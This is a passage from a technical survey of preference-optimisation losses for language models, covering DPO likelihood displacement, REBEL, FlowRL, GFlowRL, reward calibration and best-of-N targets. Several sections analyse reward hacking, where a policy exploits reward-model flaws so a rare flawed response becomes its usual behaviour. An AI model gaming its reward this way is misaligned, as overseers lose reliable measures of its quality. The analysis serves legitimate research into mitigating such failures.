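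The CHES score is meant to predict which pairs will make the preferred response's probability fall. It sums the model's hidden embeddings (its internal vectors) over the tokens of each response, then subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum from the inner product of the two sums. The score therefore has the same form as the condition on the gradients. When three models were trained on subsets of 512 pairs, subsets with higher scores produced larger falls, and subsets with low scores made the preferred responses more likely. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict the falls.

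*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that gradients from one pair change the likelihood of related responses in other pairs, and suggests this as another possible cause.

### When the fall does harm

Some fall in the log-probability of responses is normal. For responses drawn from the reference policy, the average log-ratio is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. Preferred responses are better than average, but their probability can fall even under $\pi^*$. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and form three pairs in which the higher reward wins. At $\beta=1$, the average log-ratio of the preferred responses under $\pi^*$ is 0.36. At $\beta=0.1$ it is −2.2, because the middle response wins one pair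 but loses most of its probability to the best one. A perfectly trained policy would therefore show likelihood displacement by the definition above.

Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO often works well for general instruction following, so the displacement there may be mostly benign. They found harm when they trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses per prompt, and a judge model preferred refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and lowering the probability of one made refusals in general less likely.

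This matters for set losses because responses sampled from one model are often similar. A soft target should help, although Razin and colleagues did not test one. They used a reward model to choose between two refusals and then trained on the hard label. If the two refusals had nearly equal rewards, the soft target $w$ would be close to 50:50 and would barely push them apart, unless the reward temperature was very low.

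The fall in the probability of preferred responses can also become a problem over long training. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on TL;DR summaries for four epochs. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three. The win rate against the starting model dropped from 51.8% after one epoch to 34.7% after four.

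### Remedies

A common remedy adds $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ to the loss, where $y_w$ is the preferred response. This term depends on absolute probability, so it removes the free constant, but it also pulls the policy towards imitating the dataset. In the refusal experiment it prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates by more. The term made the largest difference when Chen and colleagues left the reference policy out of InfoNCA. The MT-Bench score was then 7.15 with the term and 4.65 without it, compared with 6.45 for the starting model. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO and ASFT, which include such a term by design, did better when supervised fine-tuning came first and the preference loss followed without the term.

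Another option is to use a loss that scores each response separately. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) used one, APO-zero, instead of DPO because the responses in its pairs differed by as little as one noun phrase. Such losses don't prevent every failure, though. When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on dialogue with KTO, another loss of this kind, the average reply doubled in length and the win rate fell by 6.6%.

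Their own method, PRO, keeps the comparisons but adds an artificial *hyper response* that stands for every response outside the dataset. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so it needs no extra sampling. The pairwise version also compares each labelled response with the hyper response, using a 50:50 label. For long texts, the labelled responses have a tiny total probability, so the hyper response's log-ratio stays near zero and serves as a fixed reference point for the others. On the dialogue data, PRO's reply lengths and win rates stayed steady, while DPO's replies grew longer and its win rate fell. On UltraFeedback, the pairwise version scored 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 29.0 on IFEval, ahead of both DPO and NCA.

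Pipano and colleagues instead change the penalty with their SquaredPO loss, which divides each log-ratio by the ratio itself. If a preferred response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its log-ratio of −2.3 counts as −23, which penalizes further falls heavily. Preferred responses still became less likely, but by less than under DPO, and only 4.21% of those that fell in the first epoch kept falling. The win rate against the starting model stayed between 50.6% and 51.0% over four epochs, so SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but hardly improved the summaries.

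## Losses that estimate the normalising constant

The constant that a set loss leaves free has a correct value, $-\log Z(x)$, and some losses include an explicit estimate of it. Taking logarithms in the formula for the reward-tilted distribution gives an identity that holds for every response:

$$\log Z(x)+\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}=0.$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$ turns the left-hand side into $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi^*)$, which is zero only where the policy matches its target. Squaring this and averaging over sampled responses gives a loss with the same optimum as either direction of the KL, provided the sampling policy can produce every response.

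Each method replaces $\log Z(x)$, which nobody can compute, with some number $c$. The loss is the average of the squared *residual* $c+d(y)$, where $d(y)=s(y)-r(x,y)/\beta$ and $s(y)$ is the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy. As with a set loss, the residual can be zero on every possible response only if $c=\log Z(x)$.

### When the constant affects the gradient

For responses from a frozen sampling policy $\mu$, the gradient is

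$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(c+d(y))^2\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(c+d(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

If $\mu$ is a copy of the current policy, $c$ acts as a policy-gradient baseline and does not affect the average gradient, which is $2\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves this proportionality for a learned constant. The same algebra shows that it holds for any $c$ that does not depend on the response, even if $c$ is a very inaccurate estimate.

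When the responses are sampled from a policy $\mu$ other than $\pi_\theta$, an error in $c$ changes the expected gradient. If $c$ is too large by $\varepsilon$, the gradient has the extra term $2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$, and under gradient descent this term pushes down the log-probability of the sampled responses regardless of their reward. If $c$ is too small, the term pushes their log-probability up, as supervised fine-tuning on those responses would.

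### Cancelling the constant with two responses

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, avoid the constant by subtracting the residuals of two responses to the same prompt. In each round, REBEL samples pairs from the current policy $\pi_t$ and minimises

$$\Big(\tau\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\Big]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

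This is an ordinary regression that predicts a reward gap from the policy's log-ratios. The anchor is the latest policy, so an exact solution gives the same re-anchored update that TPO and LPO are meant to produce. The first gradient step on a fresh pair is proportional to RLOO's step with two responses. With stored pairs and a fixed reference policy instead, the regression becomes a form of reward-model distillation.

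An exact fit on every possible response is unrealistic, so Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for regressions with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. With a suitable step size, after $T$ rounds at least one of the policies has an average reward within order $\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ of any comparison policy's. $C$ is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the distribution supplying the second response, so the squared loss still needs that distribution to cover the comparison policy's responses.

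GPT-4 compared each method's TL;DR summaries with human-written ones. Iterative DPO in the table also draws two responses from the current policy, but turns their reward gap into a hard label.

| Method | Win rate, 1.4B model | Win rate, 2.8B model | KL from the fine-tuned model, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, stored pairs | 42.7% | 53.7% | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% | 28.1 |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 27.2 |
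| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 29.0 |

The comparison with iterative DPO is the most useful one for judging the loss. REBEL leads by 7 to 8 points, several times the standard deviation across three seeds, which suggests that the size of the reward gap contains information that a hard label loses. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL's 78.1% is about the same as published results for PPO (77.6%) and for RLOO with four responses (77.9%).

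In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, REBEL's first round used the same pairs as DPO, the best and worst of five responses. After that round, REBEL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for DPO. Two more rounds raised REBEL's win rate to 49.7%, but its score on Arena-Hard fell from 34.5% to 30.0%.

### Estimating the constant from the group

With more than two responses, one can solve the identity for $\log Z(x)$ and average the result:

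$$\hat c=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\Big(\frac{r_i}{\beta}-s_i\Big)=-\bar d.$$

Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, use this estimate for language models and credit earlier work on variational inference for it. Substituting $\hat c$ into the squared loss turns it into the variance of $d$ within the group, which is also an average over pairs:

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K(d_i-\bar d)^2=\frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{i,j}(d_i-d_j)^2.$$

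With $K=2$, this is REBEL's loss, apart from a constant factor and the choice of anchor. The weight of response $k$ in the gradient is $\frac2K(d_k-\bar d)$, and the weights sum to zero. If all $K$ probabilities fall by the same factor, $\hat c$ rises to compensate, so this loss constrains the group's total probability no more than a set loss does.

Although $\hat c$ is called an "estimate of $\log Z$", its average over samples from the policy is $J/\beta=\log Z(x)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is too low until the policy reaches its target. In the first section's example, with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, rewards of 0 and 1, and $\beta=0.1$, $\log Z$ is 8.4 but $\hat c$ initially averages 2. This error does no harm on-policy, where any constant works.

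In *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead estimate $Z$ itself by averaging exponentiated weights over the group. They use a weighted fine-tuning loss based on the forward KL, for models that fill in masked tokens in any order. They report that small batches cause problems, and they address these by subtracting a baseline from the weights.

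The squared loss pulls much harder on neglected responses than the reverse KL over the set does. Its weights have the constant $1/K$ in place of the factor $P_{\theta,k}$ and subtract the plain average of $d$. In the earlier example, where the best of three responses has a share of 0.001, half the squared loss gives that response a weight of −1.71, compared with −0.008 for the reverse KL and −0.664 for the forward KL. This pull has no upper limit, but it comes from stored responses. The advantage disappears on-policy because the policy hardly ever samples a response it neglects.

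Bartoldson and colleagues use the freedom to train on stored responses to run generation and training at the same time. Several processors generate responses with slightly outdated copies of the policy and add the responses to a shared store, while another trains continuously on groups from that store. The system favours recent responses for some prompts and selects responses based on reward for others. They report training at least four times as fast as the baselines, with similar or better results, on school mathematics, summarisation and the search for prompts that elicit harmful output.

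### Learning the constant: trajectory balance and FlowRL

The squared residual reached language models through *generative flow networks* (GFlowNets), which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object such as a molecule step by step, and is trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward. This is like an amount $Z$ of water entering at the start and dividing at every step, with each object receiving an amount equal to its reward. The *trajectory-balance* loss is the squared log of any mismatch along a complete path. Its general form has an extra term because several paths can lead to the same molecule. A text has only one left-to-right path, so the term disappears. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ as the reward, the loss is then the squared residual.

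FlowRL, the method of Zhu and colleagues, learns $\log Z$ with a small three-layer network. The network's input is the average of the language model's final hidden states over the prompt, and it trains alongside the policy. For each response, the loss is

$$\omega\,\Big(\log Z_\phi(x)+\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)^2,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\hat r$ is the reward standardised within a group of eight. The factor $\omega$ is a clipped ratio of new to old probability like PPO's, but computed for the whole response and treated as a constant. FlowRL uses $\beta=1/15$ (the paper itself writes the inverse, 15, as β).

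For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem. For code, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Method | Maths, 7B | Maths, 32B | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 887 | 80.9% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.1% | 1403 | 82.3% |
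| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 32.8% | 1314 | 80.1% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 37.4% | 1549 | 83.3% |

The paper's headline gains in mathematics, 10 points over GRPO and 5 over PPO, are for the 32B model. With the 7B model, the gains are 3 to 4 points and vary by benchmark. On the AMC 2023 competition, the 7B model scored 10 points lower with FlowRL than with GRPO. At 32B, GRPO ended below its starting model on the Minerva benchmark (19.0% against 27.0%), so the baseline may not have been well tuned.

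Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied reasoning. They had GPT-4o-mini rate the variety of 16 solutions to each problem from two AIME competitions, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as the best baseline. But FlowRL solved fewer than a quarter of these problems at either model size, and GPT-4o-mini rated correct and incorrect solutions alike, so the score mostly reflects the variety of wrong solutions. Removing the importance weight $\omega$ lowered the 7B model's average accuracy from 35.6% to 26.7%.

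### What length normalisation changes

Zhu and colleagues divide the log-ratio by the response length because gradients exploded on answers of up to 8,000 tokens. A residual of zero then requires

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=|y|\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}-c\Big).$$

If all responses have length $L$, the target is the reward-tilted distribution at temperature $\beta/L$, and the on-policy gradient is still proportional to the gradient of a reverse KL. For 1,000-token responses and $\beta=1/15$, the temperature is 1/15,000. At that temperature, with right-or-wrong rewards, the target is practically the reference policy conditioned on a correct answer.

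When lengths vary, the constant stops being a harmless baseline. Its contribution to the on-policy gradient is

$$2c\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]=2c\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\Big],$$

so a positive constant pushes the policy towards longer responses and a negative one towards shorter ones. (This and the following estimate come from the formulas, not from the paper.)

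FlowRL probably does not get near zero loss. If half a group is correct, the standardised rewards are 1 and −1, and zero loss would require the average log-ratio per token to differ by 30 between right and wrong answers. A correct answer can contribute little to this gap, because its log-ratio per token cannot exceed its average negative log-probability under the reference policy, which is usually below 1 for text the model might write itself. Each wrong answer would therefore have to become less likely by a factor of about $e^{29}$ per token. In training, the log-ratio is probably tiny beside a reward term of 15, and the weights are close to GRPO's standardised rewards plus a constant. FlowRL's advantage over GRPO may then come more from its importance weights and length normalisation than from matching a distribution.

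### Replacing the learned constant with noise

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GFlowRL* that the learned constant is unnecessary and harmful. Two of them, Xiaodong Liu and Jianfeng Gao, also co-wrote *FlowRL*. They reason that a randomly initialised network cannot learn $\log Z(x)$ in the few hundred updates that reinforcement learning usually takes. To test this, they replaced the network's output at every step with a new random number from a normal distribution, whose mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 1 were chosen to match the network's own outputs.

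| Constant in the loss | Maths, 7B | Maths, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned (FlowRL) | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Random | 36.2% | 44.7% |
| Group mean, with clipping (GFlowRL) | 40.9% | 50.4% |

At 7B, noise did as well as the learned constant. The gradient formula predicts roughly this for a baseline, and noise of size 1 is small next to a reward term of about 15. The result supports the claim that the network adds little at 7B. At 32B, though, the learned constant was 3.7 points better than noise, which is evidence against the claim that it contributes nothing.

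The evidence of harm comes from the public log of a FlowRL run on the 7B model. The gradient norm exceeded one million in 55 of the 421 steps, and its median over the remaining steps was about 1,100, compared with 0.2 for GRPO. Liu and colleagues attribute the large gradients to the network's poorly calibrated output. But if that output stayed close to 0.5, it could not have produced such large policy gradients by itself. Gradient norms for the random-constant version would help separate the network's effect from other causes, but the paper compares only FlowRL, GFlowRL and GRPO.

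### GFlowRL

GFlowRL replaces the network with the group mean, which it computes once from the policy that sampled the responses and then freezes. If we ignore length normalisation and clipping, the weights sum to zero on the first step, as they do for Bartoldson and colleagues, but they may not on later steps. If all the responses become less probable, every residual falls and the loss pushes their probabilities back up. The frozen mean therefore ties the group's total probability to its value under the previous policy, rather than to the correct value under $\pi^*$.

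The formula in the paper averages total log-ratios to estimate the constant, while the residual uses per-token log-ratios. The total and per-token values match at the start of training, when all log-ratios are zero, but would differ later unless the code normalises both by length.

GFlowRL also clips each residual, as computed before the update, to $[-\epsilon_{\text{low}}, \epsilon_{\text{high}}]$, with $\epsilon_{\text{low}}<\epsilon_{\text{high}}$. By the paper's formula, this leaves less room for raising probabilities than for lowering them, because good responses have negative residuals and the lower bound is tighter, although Liu and colleagues say it leaves more. Removing the clip reduced accuracy from 40.9% to 37.0%.

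The listed settings give clip bounds of 0.2 and 0.28 under the same symbols. If these bounds apply to the residuals, then at the default $\beta=1/8$ clipping changes the residuals of nearly every response in a mixed group. With half the answers correct, for example, the residuals start at −4 and 4 and become −0.2 and 0.28. The clipped residuals show only whether each answer was better or worse than the group's average. This would explain why accuracy stayed between 37.2% and 38.2% as $1/\beta$ varied from 1 to 10.

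Liu and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero when the policy equals the sampling policy, that policy is $\pi^*$. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee that training reaches $\pi^*$. The proof also omits length normalisation and assumes that the clip is inactive. They consider the distortion from length normalisation mild because lengths vary only modestly within a group of reasoning answers.

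On code, GFlowRL's 7B model outscored FlowRL on LiveCodeBench (38.6%), HumanEval+ (84.9%) and Codeforces (a rating of 1646). A 14B version reached a Codeforces rating of 2048, compared with 1904 for FlowRL and 1936 for DeepCoder-14B, which used a variant of GRPO on the same data.

The size of the lead over FlowRL in mathematics is uncertain. The scores for PPO, GRPO and FlowRL are within 0.01 points of those in the FlowRL paper, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them instead of repeating the runs. They report using 16 responses per prompt rather than 8, and different sampling settings at test time. In an appendix, a version labelled "ConstantLogZ" scored 25.3%, and an earlier method with one learned constant for all prompts scored 29.5%, both far below the version with random noise. A difference in baseline alone should not cause such gaps, so these methods probably differ in other ways,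 such as importance weighting.

The evidence for GFlowRL's stability is stronger. FlowRL failed to converge when training two mixture-of-experts models (which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks) and when training an attacker to elicit harmful output, while GFlowRL trained all three successfully. On the 30-billion-parameter model, GFlowRL raised average mathematics accuracy from 74.5% to 78.3%, and GRPO raised it to 75.8%. On the 235-billion-parameter model, 30 steps of GFlowRL raised accuracy from 81.3% to 83.4%, and 100 steps of GRPO raised it to 82.4%.

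## What it takes to read reward scores as log-probabilities

Every loss described so far treats a difference between two reward scores as a difference in log-probability. At $\beta=1$, if one response scores one point higher than another, training should multiply its odds relative to the other by $e\approx2.7$. This rule has two separate justifications.

One justification is the KL penalty. The reward-tilted distribution is the best trade-off between reward and penalty for any reward function, even one unrelated to probabilities. The score is then a utility, and $\beta$ sets how many points of reward equal one unit of KL. The other justification is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the difference $\Delta$ between two scores is already the log odds that a person prefers the first response.

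When the scores of two responses differ by $\Delta$, people choose the first with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, while $w$ gives it a share of $\sigma(\Delta/\beta)$. The two agree only if $\beta$, the divisor of the rewards, is 1. For example, if 51% of people prefer the first response, the score gap is 0.04, and the first response's share is 51% at $\beta=1$, 60% at $\beta=0.1$ and 98% at $\beta=0.01$. So at the small temperatures that most experiments use, $w$ is a sharpened version of people's preferences.

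### Calibration

A reward model is *calibrated* if its predicted choice probabilities are correct on average. For example, among the pairs where it predicts a 73% chance that people choose the first response, they choose it 73% of the time. An accurate model isn't necessarily calibrated. If we double all the scores of a calibrated model, it ranks every pair as before, but a prediction of 73% becomes 88%.

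Bradley–Terry training can easily produce scores that are too far apart. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that if one response in a pair wins every recorded comparison, the best-fitting score gap is infinite. When each pair is compared only once, a large enough reward model can keep widening the gap for every pair. Regularising the reward model or stopping its training early keeps the gaps finite, but doesn't ensure that they are the right size.

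Overconfidence by the same factor on every prompt does little harm. The ideal policy depends on the scores only through $r/\beta$, so doubling all the scores is equivalent to halving $\beta$, and tuning $\beta$ corrects for it. One can also fit the factor directly by finding the divisor that makes the scores best predict held-out human choices. A factor that varies between prompts is harmful. If the scores are twice the right size for code and half the right size for poetry, no single $\beta$ suits both.

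For some groups of people, no set of scores can match the group's preferences. Suppose a third of the group ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. Bradley–Terry training gives all three responses the same score, so the model predicts 50% for every pair.

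### More than two responses

With $K$ responses, reading $w$ as choice probabilities also requires assuming the Plackett–Luce model, under which a person asked for the best of the set picks $y_i$ with probability $\exp(r_i)/\sum_j\exp(r_j)$. The odds between two responses then do not depend on which other responses are in the set.

Near-duplicate responses violate this. Suppose half of people prefer coffee and half prefer tea, and a set contains one response that suggests tea and two that suggest coffee in slightly different words. Each pair is a 50:50 choice, so all three scores are equal and $w$ gives the two coffee responses two thirds of the probability. But half the people would still pick tea if they chose from all three.

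The RLHF target does not need the Plackett–Luce assumption. Equal shares in $w$ only mean that the policy should keep the reference policy's odds between the three responses, and those odds already reflect how many ways there are to suggest coffee. The assumption matters when the policy's output is meant to reproduce people's choices.

### Temperature

The table shows $w$ for rewards of 2, 1 and 0 at three temperatures. The last column gives the factor by which a scoring error of 0.5 on one response changes its odds relative to the others.

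| $\beta$ | $w$ | Effect of an error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.99995, 0.00005, 0.000000002) | 148 |
| 1 | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 1.65 |
| 10 | (0.367, 0.332, 0.301) | 1.05 |

At a temperature of $\beta=0.1$, the target is practically a hard label for the highest-scoring response. At $\beta=10$ it is almost uniform, so a policy that starts at the reference has little to learn. A low temperature requires more accurate scores because it magnifies scoring errors as much as real differences.

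### Standardising within the set

TPO and GRPO standardise the scores within each set of responses, which turns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 into 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The softmax of these standardised scores is (0.724, 0.213, 0.063). Standardising removes differences in scale between prompts and lets one temperature work with many reward models.

Standardisation also discards how much the responses' scores differ. Suppose eight responses are equally good and their scores differ only by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. At $\beta=1$, the raw scores give the highest-scoring response about 1.15 times the weight of the lowest, which is close to the correct ratio of 1. After standardisation, the ratio is typically around 20, so the policy learns from the reward model's noise on prompts where the responses are equally good.

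When a checker marks answers 1 or 0, the scores contain no finer differences to lose. But the other answers in the set then affect how strongly the target favours a correct answer over a wrong one, as they do under GRPO.

A checker's verdict can have a meaningful scale. In the Bayesian reading of the RLHF target, the score at $\beta=1$ is the log-probability that the response meets the standard. Suppose 98% of the answers that pass a checker are correct, and so are 10% of those that fail, perhaps because the checker rejects unusual formatting. The scores should then be $\log0.98$ for a pass and $\log0.10$ for a fail. This gap of 2.3 gives each passing answer 9.8 times the weight of each failing one in every set.

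### Errors in the reward model

Let the reward model's score be the true reward plus an error $e(x,y)$. The distribution that a perfect match produces is

$$\hat\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi^*(y\mid x)\exp\big(e(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the target for the true reward. Better matching cannot remove the second factor. It also favours responses whose errors happen to be positive, so the scores of the trained policy's responses are too high on average even if the reward model is unbiased on responses from the reference policy.

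Suppose that, under the reference policy, true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Tilting by $\exp(r/\beta)$ then raises the average of each by $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$, the average score rises by 4, but the average true reward rises by only 2. In this mild case, more optimisation always increases the average true reward, but by half as much as the average score.

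True quality falls when the reward model makes very large errors on a few responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 8 points above the others, although its true reward is 2 points below theirs. Its target probability is 0.7% at $\beta=4$, 5% at $\beta=2$ and 75% at $\beta=1$, so a moderate drop in temperature can turn a rare response into the policy's usual behaviour.

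Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human judges to label data for smaller reward models, then optimised against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The experiments on overcautious training below and the χPO analysis described earlier both start from the same problem of reward models that fail on unfamiliar data.

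### Training against a family of reward models

Fisch and colleagues' *reward-model distillation* uses a squared loss on reward differences. The loss has the same form as REBEL's but works on stored pairs with a fixed reference policy. Their proof that it reaches the RLHF optimum assumes only finite scores and data that cover every response, not the Bradley–Terry model. Because a reward model always gives finite score gaps, the loss avoids DPO's tendency to push the gap between the log-probabilities of a pair's two responses toward infinity.

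Distillation still copies the reward model's errors. To guard against them, Fisch and colleagues consider a family of plausible reward models $r^1,\dots,r^k$ and look for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_i\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r^i(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^i(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

Subtracting the reference policy's average reward matters because each reward model has its own arbitrary constant. Without the subtraction, the model with the lowest constant would always count as the worst case.

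Each reward model has its own reward-tilted distribution. According to the theorem, the solution is the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, meaning the one closest to the reference policy. For a finite family of reward models, this holds only after adding all weighted averages of its members. For example, if two reward models rank two responses in opposite ways and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, staying at the reference policy gives the best worst case. Neither model's reward-tilted distribution equals the reference policy, but the reward-tilted distribution of their average does.

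The practical loss is

$$\min_i\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r^i,\pi_\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

For each small batch of examples, training uses the reward model that the policy already fits best, and the second term pulls the policy towards the reference. This term makes training more cautious even with a single reward model. Fisch and colleagues show that adding it is equivalent to considering every reward function whose reward differences are close enough to that model's.

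Fisch and colleagues tested the approach on TL;DR summaries with PaLM-2-XS, a Google language model. They trained a reward model on the human data and treated its scores as the true reward, using them to relabel all the pairs and later to evaluate the results. The longer summary scored higher in 61% of pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary scored higher between 20% and 80% of the time, which creates a false link between length and quality. For the cautious version, they trained five reward models on subsets in which this share also varied from 20% to 80%.

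When the longer summary won in half of the pairs or fewer, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO, and distillation from the family of five reward models generally did best. When it won in more than 60% of pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best. DPO with the extra KL term but no distillation did no better than the distillation methods, so most of the gain seems to come from replacing hard labels with scores.

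The family of reward models helped because its members differed in how they scored summary length. On data that favoured short summaries, the policy often matched the reward models trained on subsets that favoured long ones. But Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the misleading feature and varied it on purpose. A family made of checkpoints from one reward model's training run brought no gain. Using the worst case over the family does not protect against an unknown flaw that all the reward models share.

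Without an artificial bias, the differences were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a Gemini model preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's in 65.8% of cases when the policy was trained with the family of reward models, 65.6% with a single reward model and 64.2% with DPO.

### Targets built from ranks

One can avoid the question of scale by using only the order of the scores. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, train a policy to imitate best-of-$N$ sampling from the reference policy. Let $c(y)$ be the probability that a random response to the same prompt scores no higher than $y$. If no single response is very likely, the best-of-$N$ distribution is approximately

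$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y\mid x)\approx\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,N\,c(y)^{N-1}.$$

This is a reward-tilted distribution with reward $\log c(y)$ and $\beta=1/(N-1)$. Any order-preserving transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged. With $N=16$, the highest-scoring response becomes 16 times as likely as under the reference policy, one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times, and the median response 0.0005 times.

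The formula has two useful consequences that the BOND paper does not use. First, $c(y)$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so the normalising constant is $1/N$ and the methods of the previous section would not have to estimate it. Second, no response's probability can rise by more than a factor of $N$, which limits the damage from scoring errors. If the model samples the flaw-exploiting response above with probability 1 in 1,000, best-of-16 sampling returns it 1.6% of the time, whether its score is 8 or 800 points too high. With $N=1{,}000$, this rises to 63%.

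The same idea works for a set loss. Ranks within the set estimate $c$, so for three responses drawn from the reference policy, the weights from best to worst are proportional to $3^{N-1}$, $2^{N-1}$ and 1. This gives (0.50, 0.33, 0.17) for $N=2$ and (0.75, 0.22, 0.03) for $N=4$. As with standardisation, the target is just as sharp when the responses are almost equally good, even though their order is then mostly noise.

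Sessa and colleagues conjecture that ranks make reward hacking less likely, partly because the logarithm penalises bad responses more than it rewards excellent ones. $\log c$ rises by 3.9 from the 1st percentile to the median, but by only 0.7 from the median to the top.

The practical algorithm J-BOND repeats best-of-2 with a slowly moving anchor. For each prompt, it draws two responses from the anchor and one from the policy. It fine-tunes on the better anchor response, which reduces the forward KL, and applies a policy gradient to the policy's response, which reduces the reverse KL. The policy's response gets a reward of $-\log16$ if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\tfrac14\log16=-\log2$, which is the correct value of $\log c$ at the median.

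With Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached higher reward-model scores at a given KL from the reference policy than ordinary policy-gradient training did at any of four penalty strengths. It doesn't require choosing $N$ in advance, but each exact round of best-of-2 doubles the effective $N$, so ten rounds amount to best-of-1,024. The protection that a small $N$ gives against scoring errors therefore disappears as training continues, and the user has to choose when to stop instead of choosing $\beta$.

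*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also replaces each score with its percentile $c$ among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. It then transforms the percentile to suit how the model will be sampled after training, for example with best-of-$N$, and uses the result as the reward in ordinary RLHF. Per-prompt percentiles correct for differences in scale between prompts, which a single $\beta$ cannot do. But they do not turn the scores into choice probabilities, because a response at the 90th percentile may be slightly or vastly better than the median.

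### Does the reference policy bias the result?

If the reward model is perfectly calibrated and $\beta=1$, the trained policy's odds of giving one response rather than another are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer that response. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, regard the reference policy's odds as a source of bias. If 70% of people prefer the first response and the reference policy favours it by 90 to 10, the trained policy favours it by 95 to 5. If the reference policy instead favours the second response by 90 to 10, the trained policy favours the second by 79 to 21, although most people prefer the first.

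In the extreme case, which they call *preference collapse*, the minority's choice practically disappears. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference policy usually gave one of the two a share close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward model's shares were much more even. They suspect that the reference policy's shares are so extreme because the responses differ in length, since each additional token lowers a response's probability.

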